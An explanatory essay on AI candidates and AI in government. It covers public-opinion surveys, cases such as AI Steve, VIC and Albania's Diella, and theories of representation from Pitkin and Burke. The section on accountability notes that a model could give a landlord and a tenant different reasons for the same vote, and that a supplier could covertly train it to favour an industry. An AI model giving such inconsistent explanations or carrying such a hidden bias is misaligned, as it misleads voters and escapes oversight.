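Mentioning politicians first may also have increased support for the algorithm. University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes an experiment on job recruitment with more than 11,000 people in eight European countries. Those who first thought about discrimination by human recruiters worried less about discrimination by AI. A question that opens with cutting the number of politicians could have a similar effect, though people may feel differently about politicians, whom they elect, than about recruiters.

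Pickering and colleagues' wording may bias answers in the opposite direction, because "AI or robots" could make people imagine a humanoid robot on the front bench. The researchers also excluded about a quarter of their British sample for skipping a question or answering "don't know", so the 80 percent is a share of people with a definite opinion. But the British were already sceptical in 2021, when only about three in ten backed IE University's proposal, compared with 66 percent of Spaniards and 75 percent of Chinese respondents.

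In the Collective Intelligence Project's results, ten times as many people thought AI could decide better as wanted it to decide. These answers can both be sincere, since a woman may think her neighbour understands the school budget better and still want a vote on it. Only 8.4 percent wanted a human to decide for them, while almost half wanted to decide themselves with an AI explaining the issues. Much of the opposition was therefore to handing over decisions at all, whether to a person or a machine.

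About 27 percent of participants would let an AI represent their arguments, and 9.5 percent would send one to a meeting in their place. But 66 percent said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decided more accurately than humans. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35 and all of them were online, so a representative sample might well be warier.

CleanTechnica's *Study suggests people trust AI more that government and social media* (2026) reports that 58 percent of people trust chatbots more than their elected representatives. That may be a reason for them to ask a chatbot for advice, but it doesn't mean they want one in parliament. Attitudes could still be shifting. *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that the share of people who agreed that AI could make better decisions than their representatives rose slightly in each round between March and August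 2025.

### Politicians, an AI, or both

Starke and Lünich (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making*, avoided some of these problems by changing only who made the decision. In April 2019 they gave 572 members of a German volunteer panel the same pie chart about the EU's annual budget, with a short text that differed by group. One group read that politicians decide how to divide the money. A second read that an AI system would decide, and a third that politicians would pass a budget the AI suggested.

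On five-point scales, people rated the AI's decision-making about a third of a point lower than the politicians' for fairness and appropriateness. They were also less willing to accept the AI's budget, by about the same amount, even though it was identical to the politicians'. They thought the AI was less likely to achieve goals such as better transport links and environmental protection, but by only 0.2 points.

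When politicians had the final say, the AI's involvement made no detectable difference to any of these ratings. It did make people feel that citizens had less influence, by about a quarter of a point, compared with half a point when the AI decided alone. The politicians also scored low on citizen influence, at 1.9 out of 5.

One weakness is that the politicians' version described how the EU really works, while both AI versions were openly hypothetical. People may have preferred the existing system partly because it exists. The experiment also predates ChatGPT, and many Germans have since used a chatbot.

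König asked members of a representative German online panel to rate six uses of AI, from routine paperwork to standing for election, which he believed an AI had already done in Tokyo. Support fell as the AI's authority grew. Only routine administrative work scored above the middle of the scale, and support was very low both for an AI that makes decisions in place of politicians and for one that stands for election. About 10 percent of respondents gave these two uses three or more out of five, including those who were neutral.

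Even this doesn't measure how many people would vote for an AI, because a voter can believe that anyone should be free to stand for office and still never vote for Citizen Skwith.

Other research suggests that people object to the role more than to the technology. In a study of 17,000 people in 16 OECD countries, Magistro found that 55.6 percent supported most of the reasons for governments to use algorithms. *How do citizens perceive the use of Artificial Intelligence*, which covers three British studies, found that people wanted AI to advise human decision-makers and to have much less weight than politicians, experts or ordinary citizens.

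### Trust in AI or distrust of politicians

Younger people and men tend to be more favourable to AI in politics. About 60 percent of Europeans aged 25 to 34 backed IE University's proposal in 2021, while most people over 55 opposed it. Pickering and colleagues found that British graduates were keener than non-graduates on AI that helps members of parliament, but less keen on AI that decides for them.

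People who see AI as beneficial, or who know how it can help them, are also more willing to let it make political decisions, and people who fear it are less willing. But all these factors together, including age, sex, education and trust, explained only about an eighth of the variation in support for AI decision-makers, so they are poor predictors of any one person's view.

Distrust of politicians does not seem to drive support for AI decision-makers. Pickering and colleagues found that people in Japan who trusted the government were slightly more favourable to AI decision-makers, and that trust made no clear difference in the UK. In Germany, König found that discontent with politics barely predicted support.

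What people wanted from democracy mattered more in his survey. Those who valued competing views and the chance to contest decisions were less willing to let AI replace politicians. Populists, who want politicians to carry out the will of the people directly, were also less willing. People who thought it was fine for politicians to do whatever works, as long as citizens got what they wanted, were more willing. Surprisingly, people who wanted experts to govern were not more willing, perhaps because they had human experts in mind.

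Distrust of a particular official seems to increase support for letting an AI make the decision instead. In the summer of 2024, DiGiuseppe, Paula and Rommel (2025), in *Ad Machina*, asked about 2,500 Americans whether an AI should set the Federal Reserve's interest rate. Donald Trump had first chosen Jerome Powell to chair the Fed, and Joe Biden later kept him, so the researchers could truthfully describe him as either party's appointee. Support for the AI rose when people learned that a president from the other party had appointed Powell. Among those who changed their belief about Powell's party because of this information, it rose by more than 45 percent.

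These findings are consistent with each other if people turn to AI mainly when the side they oppose is in power, rather than because they distrust politicians in general. Some evidence from other countries is consistent with this explanation. In *Political ideology shapes support for the use of AI in policy-making*, Gur, Hameiri and Maaravi questioned 703 Israelis during the crisis over their right-wing government's planned reform and found that left-wing people were more favourable to AI in government. In the UK, where Labour had taken office four months before the survey, Pickering and colleagues found that right-wing people were more favourable.

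This is weak evidence for a general rule. Pickering and colleagues suggest instead that British conservatives associate AI with economic growth. They found no clear difference between left and right in Japan, which had a conservative government.

Such support may not help an AI candidate much, because a Republican who would rather have an algorithm than a Democrat's appointee set interest rates can vote for a Republican in an election. Disliking politicians also doesn't make people believe what AI tells them about politics. According to caucusai's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?*, 36 percent of people in an American poll found information from candidates more trustworthy, while 14 percent preferred AI-generated information.

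### What the vote totals can show

AI Steve's last place in Brighton is weak evidence of how voters judge AI candidates, because British independents nearly always lose. Beyond the Vote's *Steve AI* reports that 459 independents stood in the 2024 general election and 7 of them, under 2%, won.

The size of AI Steve's vote is only slightly more informative. Suppose the AI halved Steve Endacott's support. Without it, he would have had 358 votes instead of 179. On UK Parliament's figures, he would still have finished sixth of eight, with 0.7 percent of the vote, and lost his deposit. Even an effect that large would be hard to see in a result this small. It would be more useful to compare him with independents who were equally unknown and also lived 200 miles from the constituency, but got less press attention.

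Victor Miller's 3 percent in Cheyenne is harder to interpret, because the ballot listed his own name and some of his voters may not have heard of VIC. Gaitana's ballot label made the AI obvious, but people who voted for it in the Senate race had to give up their vote in the national one.

Novelty could have helped or hurt all three. It drew journalists to a library meet-and-greet in Wyoming and probably won a few joke votes, but it may also have put off people who would have considered the same proposals from an ordinary candidate. The other candidates on the ballot matter too, especially in a small field. In Brighton, for example, a voter who wanted to mock the election could choose the Monster Raving Loony Party instead of AI Steve.

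Michihito Matsuda's small gain in Tama is the closest thing to a before-and-after comparison, because he ran first without an AI and then, four years later, with one. But he may also have become better known in those four years.

Team Mirai's success in Japan doesn't settle the question either, because its voters elected people, such as Takahiro Anno, who can overrule their software. Those voters might still refuse to vote for a machine. Pickering and colleagues' respondents rated AI that helps members of parliament higher than AI that decides for politicians. On a five-point scale, the British averages were 2.1 for AI that helps and 1.4 for AI that decides, and the Japanese averages were 2.5 and 2.2.

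Despite those lukewarm Japanese averages, Team Mirai won seats with a small share of the vote. Under proportional representation, a party needs only a committed minority to win seats, so most people's opinion of it hardly matters. An AI candidate with a human proxy could win a seat the same way, even with low average support in a survey.

### An experiment that could answer the question

In a 2024 British poll, the company AIPRM showed 2,000 people two anonymous sets of promises, one from the Conservative Party of Rishi Sunak, then the prime minister, and one written by ChatGPT. ChatGPT's won by 46 percent to 23. Turner, writing for the news site DIGIT, reported that almost half of Britons would vote for an AI candidate over Sunak. But since nobody knew which promises were ChatGPT's, the poll showed only that a chatbot can write appealing promises, not that anyone would trust it to keep them.

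Researchers could show everyone the same platform and randomly vary who would carry it out. One group would read about a fictional candidate, Anna Reed, who makes her own decisions. Another would read that Reed consults an AI and then decides, and a third that the AI is the real candidate and Reed will cast its votes, because the law requires a person to hold the office. Everyone would then choose between this candidate, the same ordinary rival and not voting. With about 1,600 people in each group, the researchers could reliably detect a difference of five percentage points. A larger sample would also let them vary the rival's party, to see whether the AI does better against a politician the voter dislikes. They should ask participants afterwards who would have made the decisions, since some will have missed it. Because a vote in a survey has no consequences, they could repeat the experiment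 in a real election with low stakes, such as one for a student council.

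## Could an AI, or a person bound by one, legitimately represent voters?

Winning an election would not settle whether an AI candidate represents anybody. A mayor acts in the name of the whole city, including residents who voted for someone else, and those residents need some reason to accept her decisions as made on their behalf. Theorists disagree about the reason, but many start from the work of the American political theorist Hanna Pitkin.

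### Pitkin's account of representation

To represent people, in Pitkin's definition, is to "make present again" those who are absent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Representation* describes the separate views of the concept that she identified in 1967. They come down to five questions about a representative:

- Authorisation: how did the representative get the position?
- Accountability: can constituents punish the representative, or at least get an explanation?
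- Likeness: does the representative resemble them or share their experiences?
- Symbol: do they accept the representative as standing for them, as they might accept a flag or a monarch?
- Acting for others: do the representative's actions serve their interests?

A politician can do well on some of these and badly on others, for example by winning a seat fairly and then ignoring their constituents.

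| | AI candidate | Human proxy bound by an AI | Human advised by an AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | Not under current election laws | Yes, for the person | Yes |
| Accountability | Can produce explanations, but voters can't punish it | Voters can remove the person, who may blame the software | Yes |
| Likeness | Possible for opinions, not for experiences | Possible, but it hardly affects decisions | Possible |
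| Symbol | Possible, if people accept it | Possible | Possible |
| Acting for others | Disputed | Doubtful, if the person never uses judgement | Yes |

Lack of authorisation is the easiest problem to fix, because a legislature could change the law to let software stand for election. Voters would still need to know what they were authorising, which is difficult if the supplier can update the model after the election.

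Software might resemble voters more closely than one would expect. A model that had learned what every resident of Brighton thought about bus lanes could match their opinions more closely than Steve Endacott, who lived 200 miles away, but it would have no experience of taking the bus. The political theorist Melissa Williams argues that groups with a history of betrayal by outsiders have good reason to want representatives from among their own members. Gaitana's proxies came from Indigenous communities, but their promise to follow an online count would have left them little room to draw on their own experience.

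Acting for others is the hardest part of representation for a proxy to satisfy. Pitkin writes that a representative "must really act, be independent", while the voters must in some sense act through him. Victor Miller planned to put documents into VIC and cast the vote it returned. He would have held the office, but the software would have made all the judgements.

An AI could more easily become an informal representative. The philosopher Wendy Salkin argues that a person can become one when an audience treats them as speaking for a group, even though nobody chose them. If journalists asked Gaitana's chatbot what Colombia's Indigenous peoples wanted and printed its answers, the chatbot could influence how others saw those peoples even if it won no votes.

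### Burke, delegates and trustees

In November 1774 the voters of Bristol elected two members of parliament who disagreed about whether constituents could give their member binding instructions. Henry Cruger thought they could, while Edmund Burke explained in his *Speech to the Electors of Bristol* why he thought they could not.

Burke accepted that voters' wishes should carry great weight with a member of Parliament, and that the member should always put their interests before his own. But he thought the member also owed them his judgement. His main objection to instructions from voters was that "the determination precedes the discussion". The people deciding might be three hundred miles from those who had heard the arguments.

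Theorists now call a representative who follows voters' instructions a delegate and one who uses their own judgement a trustee. Pitkin thought both views were partly right. Representatives must serve their constituents' interests, but constituents can judge for themselves, and a representative who keeps doing things they object to isn't really representing them.

Software weakens Burke's practical objection. Gaitana's users could have read a summary of a debate in the evening and voted the next morning from anywhere in Colombia. But Burke cared about whether the people deciding had listened to the other side, and faster communication doesn't ensure that they have.

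Miller's promise fits neither model, since he would have followed neither the voters' instructions nor his own judgement. Andrew Rehfeld, another political theorist, separates three things that the old distinction combines: whose good representatives aim at, whose judgement they rely on, and how far they respond to the threat of losing office. This describes Miller's promise better, because he could have aimed at the good of all Cheyenne and worried about re-election while relying entirely on a third party's judgement. Takahiro Anno also uses AI to listen to voters, but he relies on his own judgement when he votes.

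One part of Burke's theory unexpectedly supports the case for VIC. In *The Concept of Representation* (1967), Pitkin points out that Burke treated interests as having "an objective, impersonal, unattached reality". If Bristol's true interest in trade exists whether or not its merchants recognise it, a machine that reads every document might find it more reliably than a politician. Burke would presumably answer that members discover the common good by arguing with one another in parliament, which a chatbot that answers yes or no to a file of documents does not do.

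According to an editor's note to the Bristol speech, Burke acted against his constituents' wishes and, as a result, had no chance of winning there again by 1780. He withdrew and accepted a safe seat from his patron, Lord Rockingham. Bristol's voters could stop him from representing them, but he stayed in parliament until 1794.

### The free mandate

Many constitutions have since adopted Burke's position. Germany's Basic Law describes members of its parliament as "not bound by orders or instructions", and France's constitution declares binding mandates void. Denmark's binds members to their own consciences and not to directions from their voters. Lawyers call this rule the free mandate.

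Under a free mandate, a human proxy may promise to obey an AI and may keep the promise, but no voter can get a court to enforce it, even if he signed a contract. If the Synthetic Party had won a seat, its member could have ignored Leader Lars. Britain has no free-mandate clause, but in 1947 the House of Commons resolved that members should not make contracts with outside bodies that limit their freedom to act in parliament. Endacott could have let his validators guide him, but a contract to obey them would have conflicted with that resolution.

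In law, a proxy who has promised to vote as an AI directs is just a human with an unusually influential adviser. This is bad for voters who relied on the promise, but it helps everyone else, because every vote is the proxy's own act and he can't claim that he had no choice.

The rule does not settle what he ought to do. Suppose the software recommends closing a rural clinic, and the proxy believes people will die as a result. Either he obeys and does something he thinks is seriously wrong and could have avoided, or he refuses and breaks the promise that won him the seat. He could prevent much of this conflict by telling voters before the election when he would refuse, and then publishing every refusal with his reasons. His promise would then be weaker but much easier to defend.

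Supporters of AI candidates can fairly reply that many members of parliament already vote as they are told. A backbencher who follows her party in nearly every vote isn't exercising much of the judgement Burke called for either. But she can argue with the party's leaders before the vote, and they have to face the voters too, whereas it is hard to say the same of a language model.

In Colombia, the programme that a candidate for mayor or governor registers counts as a mandate from the voters, who can try to recall a winner who doesn't carry it out. Carlos Redondo ran for the Senate as an AI candidate's proxy, but a proxy might do better to run for mayor, because he could put the promise to obey the software in his registered programme. It is unclear whether a court would accept that promise as a programme.

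### Software delegates and constant consultation

César Hidalgo, a physicist who studies how societies use knowledge, proposed a more radical scheme in a 2018 talk. The legislature would have one software delegate for each citizen, trained on information that citizen chose to provide. The delegate would vote on bills for the citizen, who could let it vote automatically or check its choices first.

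Hidalgo's proposal solves a problem with online consultation, because people too busy to take part would still have votes cast for them. Voters with an unusual mix of views would also not have to choose the least bad party.

The delegates would have to predict their owners' opinions, and the kind of mistakes they made would matter more than how many they made. Suppose 52 percent of citizens support a bill, and each delegate has a 10 percent chance of getting its owner's view wrong, whichever side the owner is on. The delegates would cast 51.6 percent of their votes for the bill (90 percent of 52, plus 10 percent of 48). The bill would still pass, because most of the errors cancel out.

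Now suppose the software mistakes 10 percent of the bill's supporters for opponents, but only 2 percent of its opponents for supporters. The delegates would cast 47.8 percent of their votes for the bill, and it would fail. They would have made fewer mistakes overall, but most of them would count against the bill. If most citizens used delegates from the same company, a small bias could reverse close votes without any individual noticing much wrong with their own delegate.

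Less ambitious schemes could give voters more contact with politicians. Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders argue in *AI and Voter Engagement* (Schneier on Security) that AI could let campaigns hold two-way conversations with voters on a massive scale. Their examples include Anno's party and Washington, D.C., where the mayor's administration has used an AI tool to collect residents' views on the city's AI policy.

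An AI could talk with far more voters than a politician can. If a member of parliament with 74,786 electors gave each of them ten minutes, she would need about 12,500 hours, or six years of full-time work. AI Steve, which could supposedly hold 10,000 conversations at once, would need 80 minutes. Many of those people would otherwise never speak to a politician or to anything that reports to one. But listening is only useful if somebody acts on what voters say, and a member who receives a summary of the conversations has not spoken to the voters herself.

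Consistency is another possible advantage. Before an election, voters could ask an AI candidate how it would vote on a thousand past bills. If its makers then didn't change the model, the answers would probably predict its votes better than a typical manifesto predicts a politician's. The political theorist Jane Mansbridge argues that choosing a representative who already shares voters' aims can work better than monitoring and punishing one who doesn't. Checking whether a candidate shares those aims would be unusually easy with an AI.

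Lobbyists could examine an AI representative just as easily. A property developer with access to the same model could try a thousand versions of a planning application and submit the one that got a "yes". Human politicians are harder to test this way, partly because they remember who keeps lobbying them.

### When 251 people decide

Endacott's and Redondo's schemes would have let participants instruct the representative instead of leaving the decision to a model. This raises the question of how many people would give instructions.

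If 500 of the 74,786 electors in the same constituency take an active part, and a simple majority of them fixes the member's vote, 251 people, or 0.34 percent of the electorate, can decide it.

The 500 participants are not only few but also volunteers, and people who volunteer for political consultations are not a random sample. A random sample of 500 would usually give results within about four or five percentage points of the whole constituency's views. But suppose 40 percent of electors support a bill, and supporters are twice as likely as opponents to take part. About 57 percent of participants will then support it, and the member will have to vote for a bill that most of the constituency opposes. Recruiting 5,000 participants would not help if supporters were still twice as likely to join.

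A close vote is also easy to change. If the 500 participants split 240 to 260 against the bill, a campaign group could reverse the result by recruiting 21 more supporters to vote.

Supporters of these schemes have a good reply: an ordinary member decides alone and may have spoken mainly to lobbyists and party colleagues, while the proxy is instructed by 251 constituents, and anyone else is free to join them. But the ordinary member has to face all 74,786 electors at the next election, so she has a reason to think about those who never write to her. The 251 don't stand for election, so if the electors vote out the proxy, his instructors will keep their accounts on the platform and can offer to instruct his successor.

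The software could also influence the opinions it was supposed to collect. Fossen (2019), in *Constructivism and the Logic of Political Representation*, describes the more general worry that if politicians shape what voters want, voters' preferences can't serve as an independent test of how well those politicians represent them. Suppose 225 of 500 participants would support a bill after reading it in full, but an AI-written summary wins over another 26. The member then votes yes with 251 supporters, a majority that the summary helped to create. Chatbots have produced bigger shifts than this in experiments, though those chatbots were being used to persuade people.

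A fairer scheme would choose the 500 by lot, pay them for their time, and have both sides write the summary. Some theorists defend lotteries as a way to authorise representatives. The member should treat the result as strong evidence of what informed constituents want, rather than an order, because a sample can be wrong about a bill that changes the following week.

### No one to punish

The simplest objection to an AI representative is that voters can't punish it. They can vote it out, but it has no career to lose and no reputation it cares about, so the prospect of defeat gives it no reason to behave better. Its makers might care about losing, but voters may not know who they are.

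Mansbridge's work suggests a partial answer. She distinguishes accountability through punishment from an older sense of the word, giving an account of what one has done and why. Her example is the US Supreme Court. Voters can't remove its judges, but the judges publish opinions explaining their decisions. A chatbot could explain every decision to every constituent, in any language, and answer follow-up questions for as long as they liked.

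A language model's explanation of a decision is more generated text, and it may not describe what produced the decision. The model could also give a landlord one reason for a vote on rents and his tenant another. A Supreme Court opinion is the same for every reader, and lawyers can quote it back to the judges in later cases. An AI representative would need something similar, such as one published explanation for each decision, signed by a person who would answer for that decision.

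Hidden control is harder to deal with. Both Miller and OpenAI could influence VIC's answers, for example. A defender could fairly reply that human politicians have donors and advisers whose influence is also hard to see. A campaign could publish its software's instructions, which would help, but they reveal only part of what determines the answers. A supplier could train a model to be gentle with a particular industry, and the published instructions wouldn't show it.

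### Diella in office

Albania's AI "minister", Diella, is a real test of accountability. Nobody elected it, but many human ministers have never won an election either, and they depend on a prime minister who answers to parliament.

Diella started in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on the Albanian government's website, where it helped people obtain documents. That September, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that it would take over all decisions on public tenders and make them "100-percent corruption-free", according to Dawn's *Albania names AI-generated minister to avoid corruption* (2025). A week later, the government played parliament a speech in which the avatar said that the constitution "doesn't speak of chromosomes, of flesh or blood", according to Semini's *Albania’s AI-generated minister addresses parliament* (2025).

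Albania's constitution requires ministers to be mentally competent citizens over 18, according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister*. That rules out Diella about as firmly as Wyoming's election code rules out VIC.

The government never quite tested this requirement, because it did not formally appoint Diella to the cabinet. DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) reports that Diella was missing from the official list of ministers. Instead, a presidential decree made Rama, the most powerful politician in the country, responsible for the "establishment and functioning of the virtual minister".

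That arrangement is clearer than many, but it doesn't help much with individual decisions. If a company loses a contract to build a bridge and suspects that the software misread its bid, it needs to know why it lost and which official can reconsider the decision. Opposition politicians can question Rama about the system in general, but he can't personally account for every tender. The government has promised to let outsiders audit Diella's decisions. As of August 2026, though, it had not fully set out how Diella would oversee tenders, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026).

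The same report undermines the claim that software makes tenders immune to bribery. Prosecutors accuse senior officials at AKSHI, the state agency that built Diella, of rigging tenders for a criminal group and taking kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director but had not indicted them by August. The tenders in question did not include Diella's own development, but using a chatbot does little to prevent corruption if someone can bribe the people who run it. AKSHI also relied on technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Pérez (2026), in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, so foreign suppliers have some control over the system too.

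Diella has faced two legal challenges. In one, the actor Anila Bisha sued over the avatar's face and voice, which she says the government used without her permission. She asked for €1 million in damages and a suspension of their use, DW reports. The government denies misusing her likeness.

The other case went to the Constitutional Court, where 39 opposition members of parliament asked the judges to strike down the parts of two presidential decrees that concerned the virtual minister. The court rejected the request on 8 October 2026. Epoka e Re's *Gjykata Kushtetuese rrëzon kërkesën e PD-së për ‘ministren virtuale’ Diella* (2026) reproduces its explanation, which considers three possible grounds for hearing the case:

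1. The court can review general rules made by public bodies. But the decrees affected only the prime minister and created no new powers or structures, so they were not general rules.
2. It can settle disputes between branches of government over their powers. But the 39 members were not a party to any such dispute or directly harmed by one.
3. It can decide whether someone is eligible for a constitutional office. But Diella did not hold one.

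The court gave its full reasons on 9 November. It held that the rules on who may be a minister don't apply to Diella because Diella is a program with no legal capacity of its own, according to Zëri's *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026). Diella is not a ministry either, since it has no organisation, property or legal responsibility. Two judges dissented and would have struck down the provisions as unconstitutional.

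The government could keep Diella, its virtual minister, because Diella was not legally a minister. But the court also stated that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace public powers. If officials take that seriously, whoever the law authorises to award a contract remains responsible for it and can't defend a bad award by saying that Diella chose the winner.

Rama now describes Diella in similar terms. At the United Nations in September 2026, he said that no machine carries democratic legitimacy, and that every decision affecting the public needs a legal mandate, a human institution and a named person whom people can hold to account (Zëri's *Rama* (2026)). That is very different from giving a chatbot all decisions on public tenders. The decrees remain in force, and the court calls Diella a tool for processing data in public procurement. In practice, that would make Diella an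 adviser, and the government still needs to tell bidders the names of the officials Diella advises.
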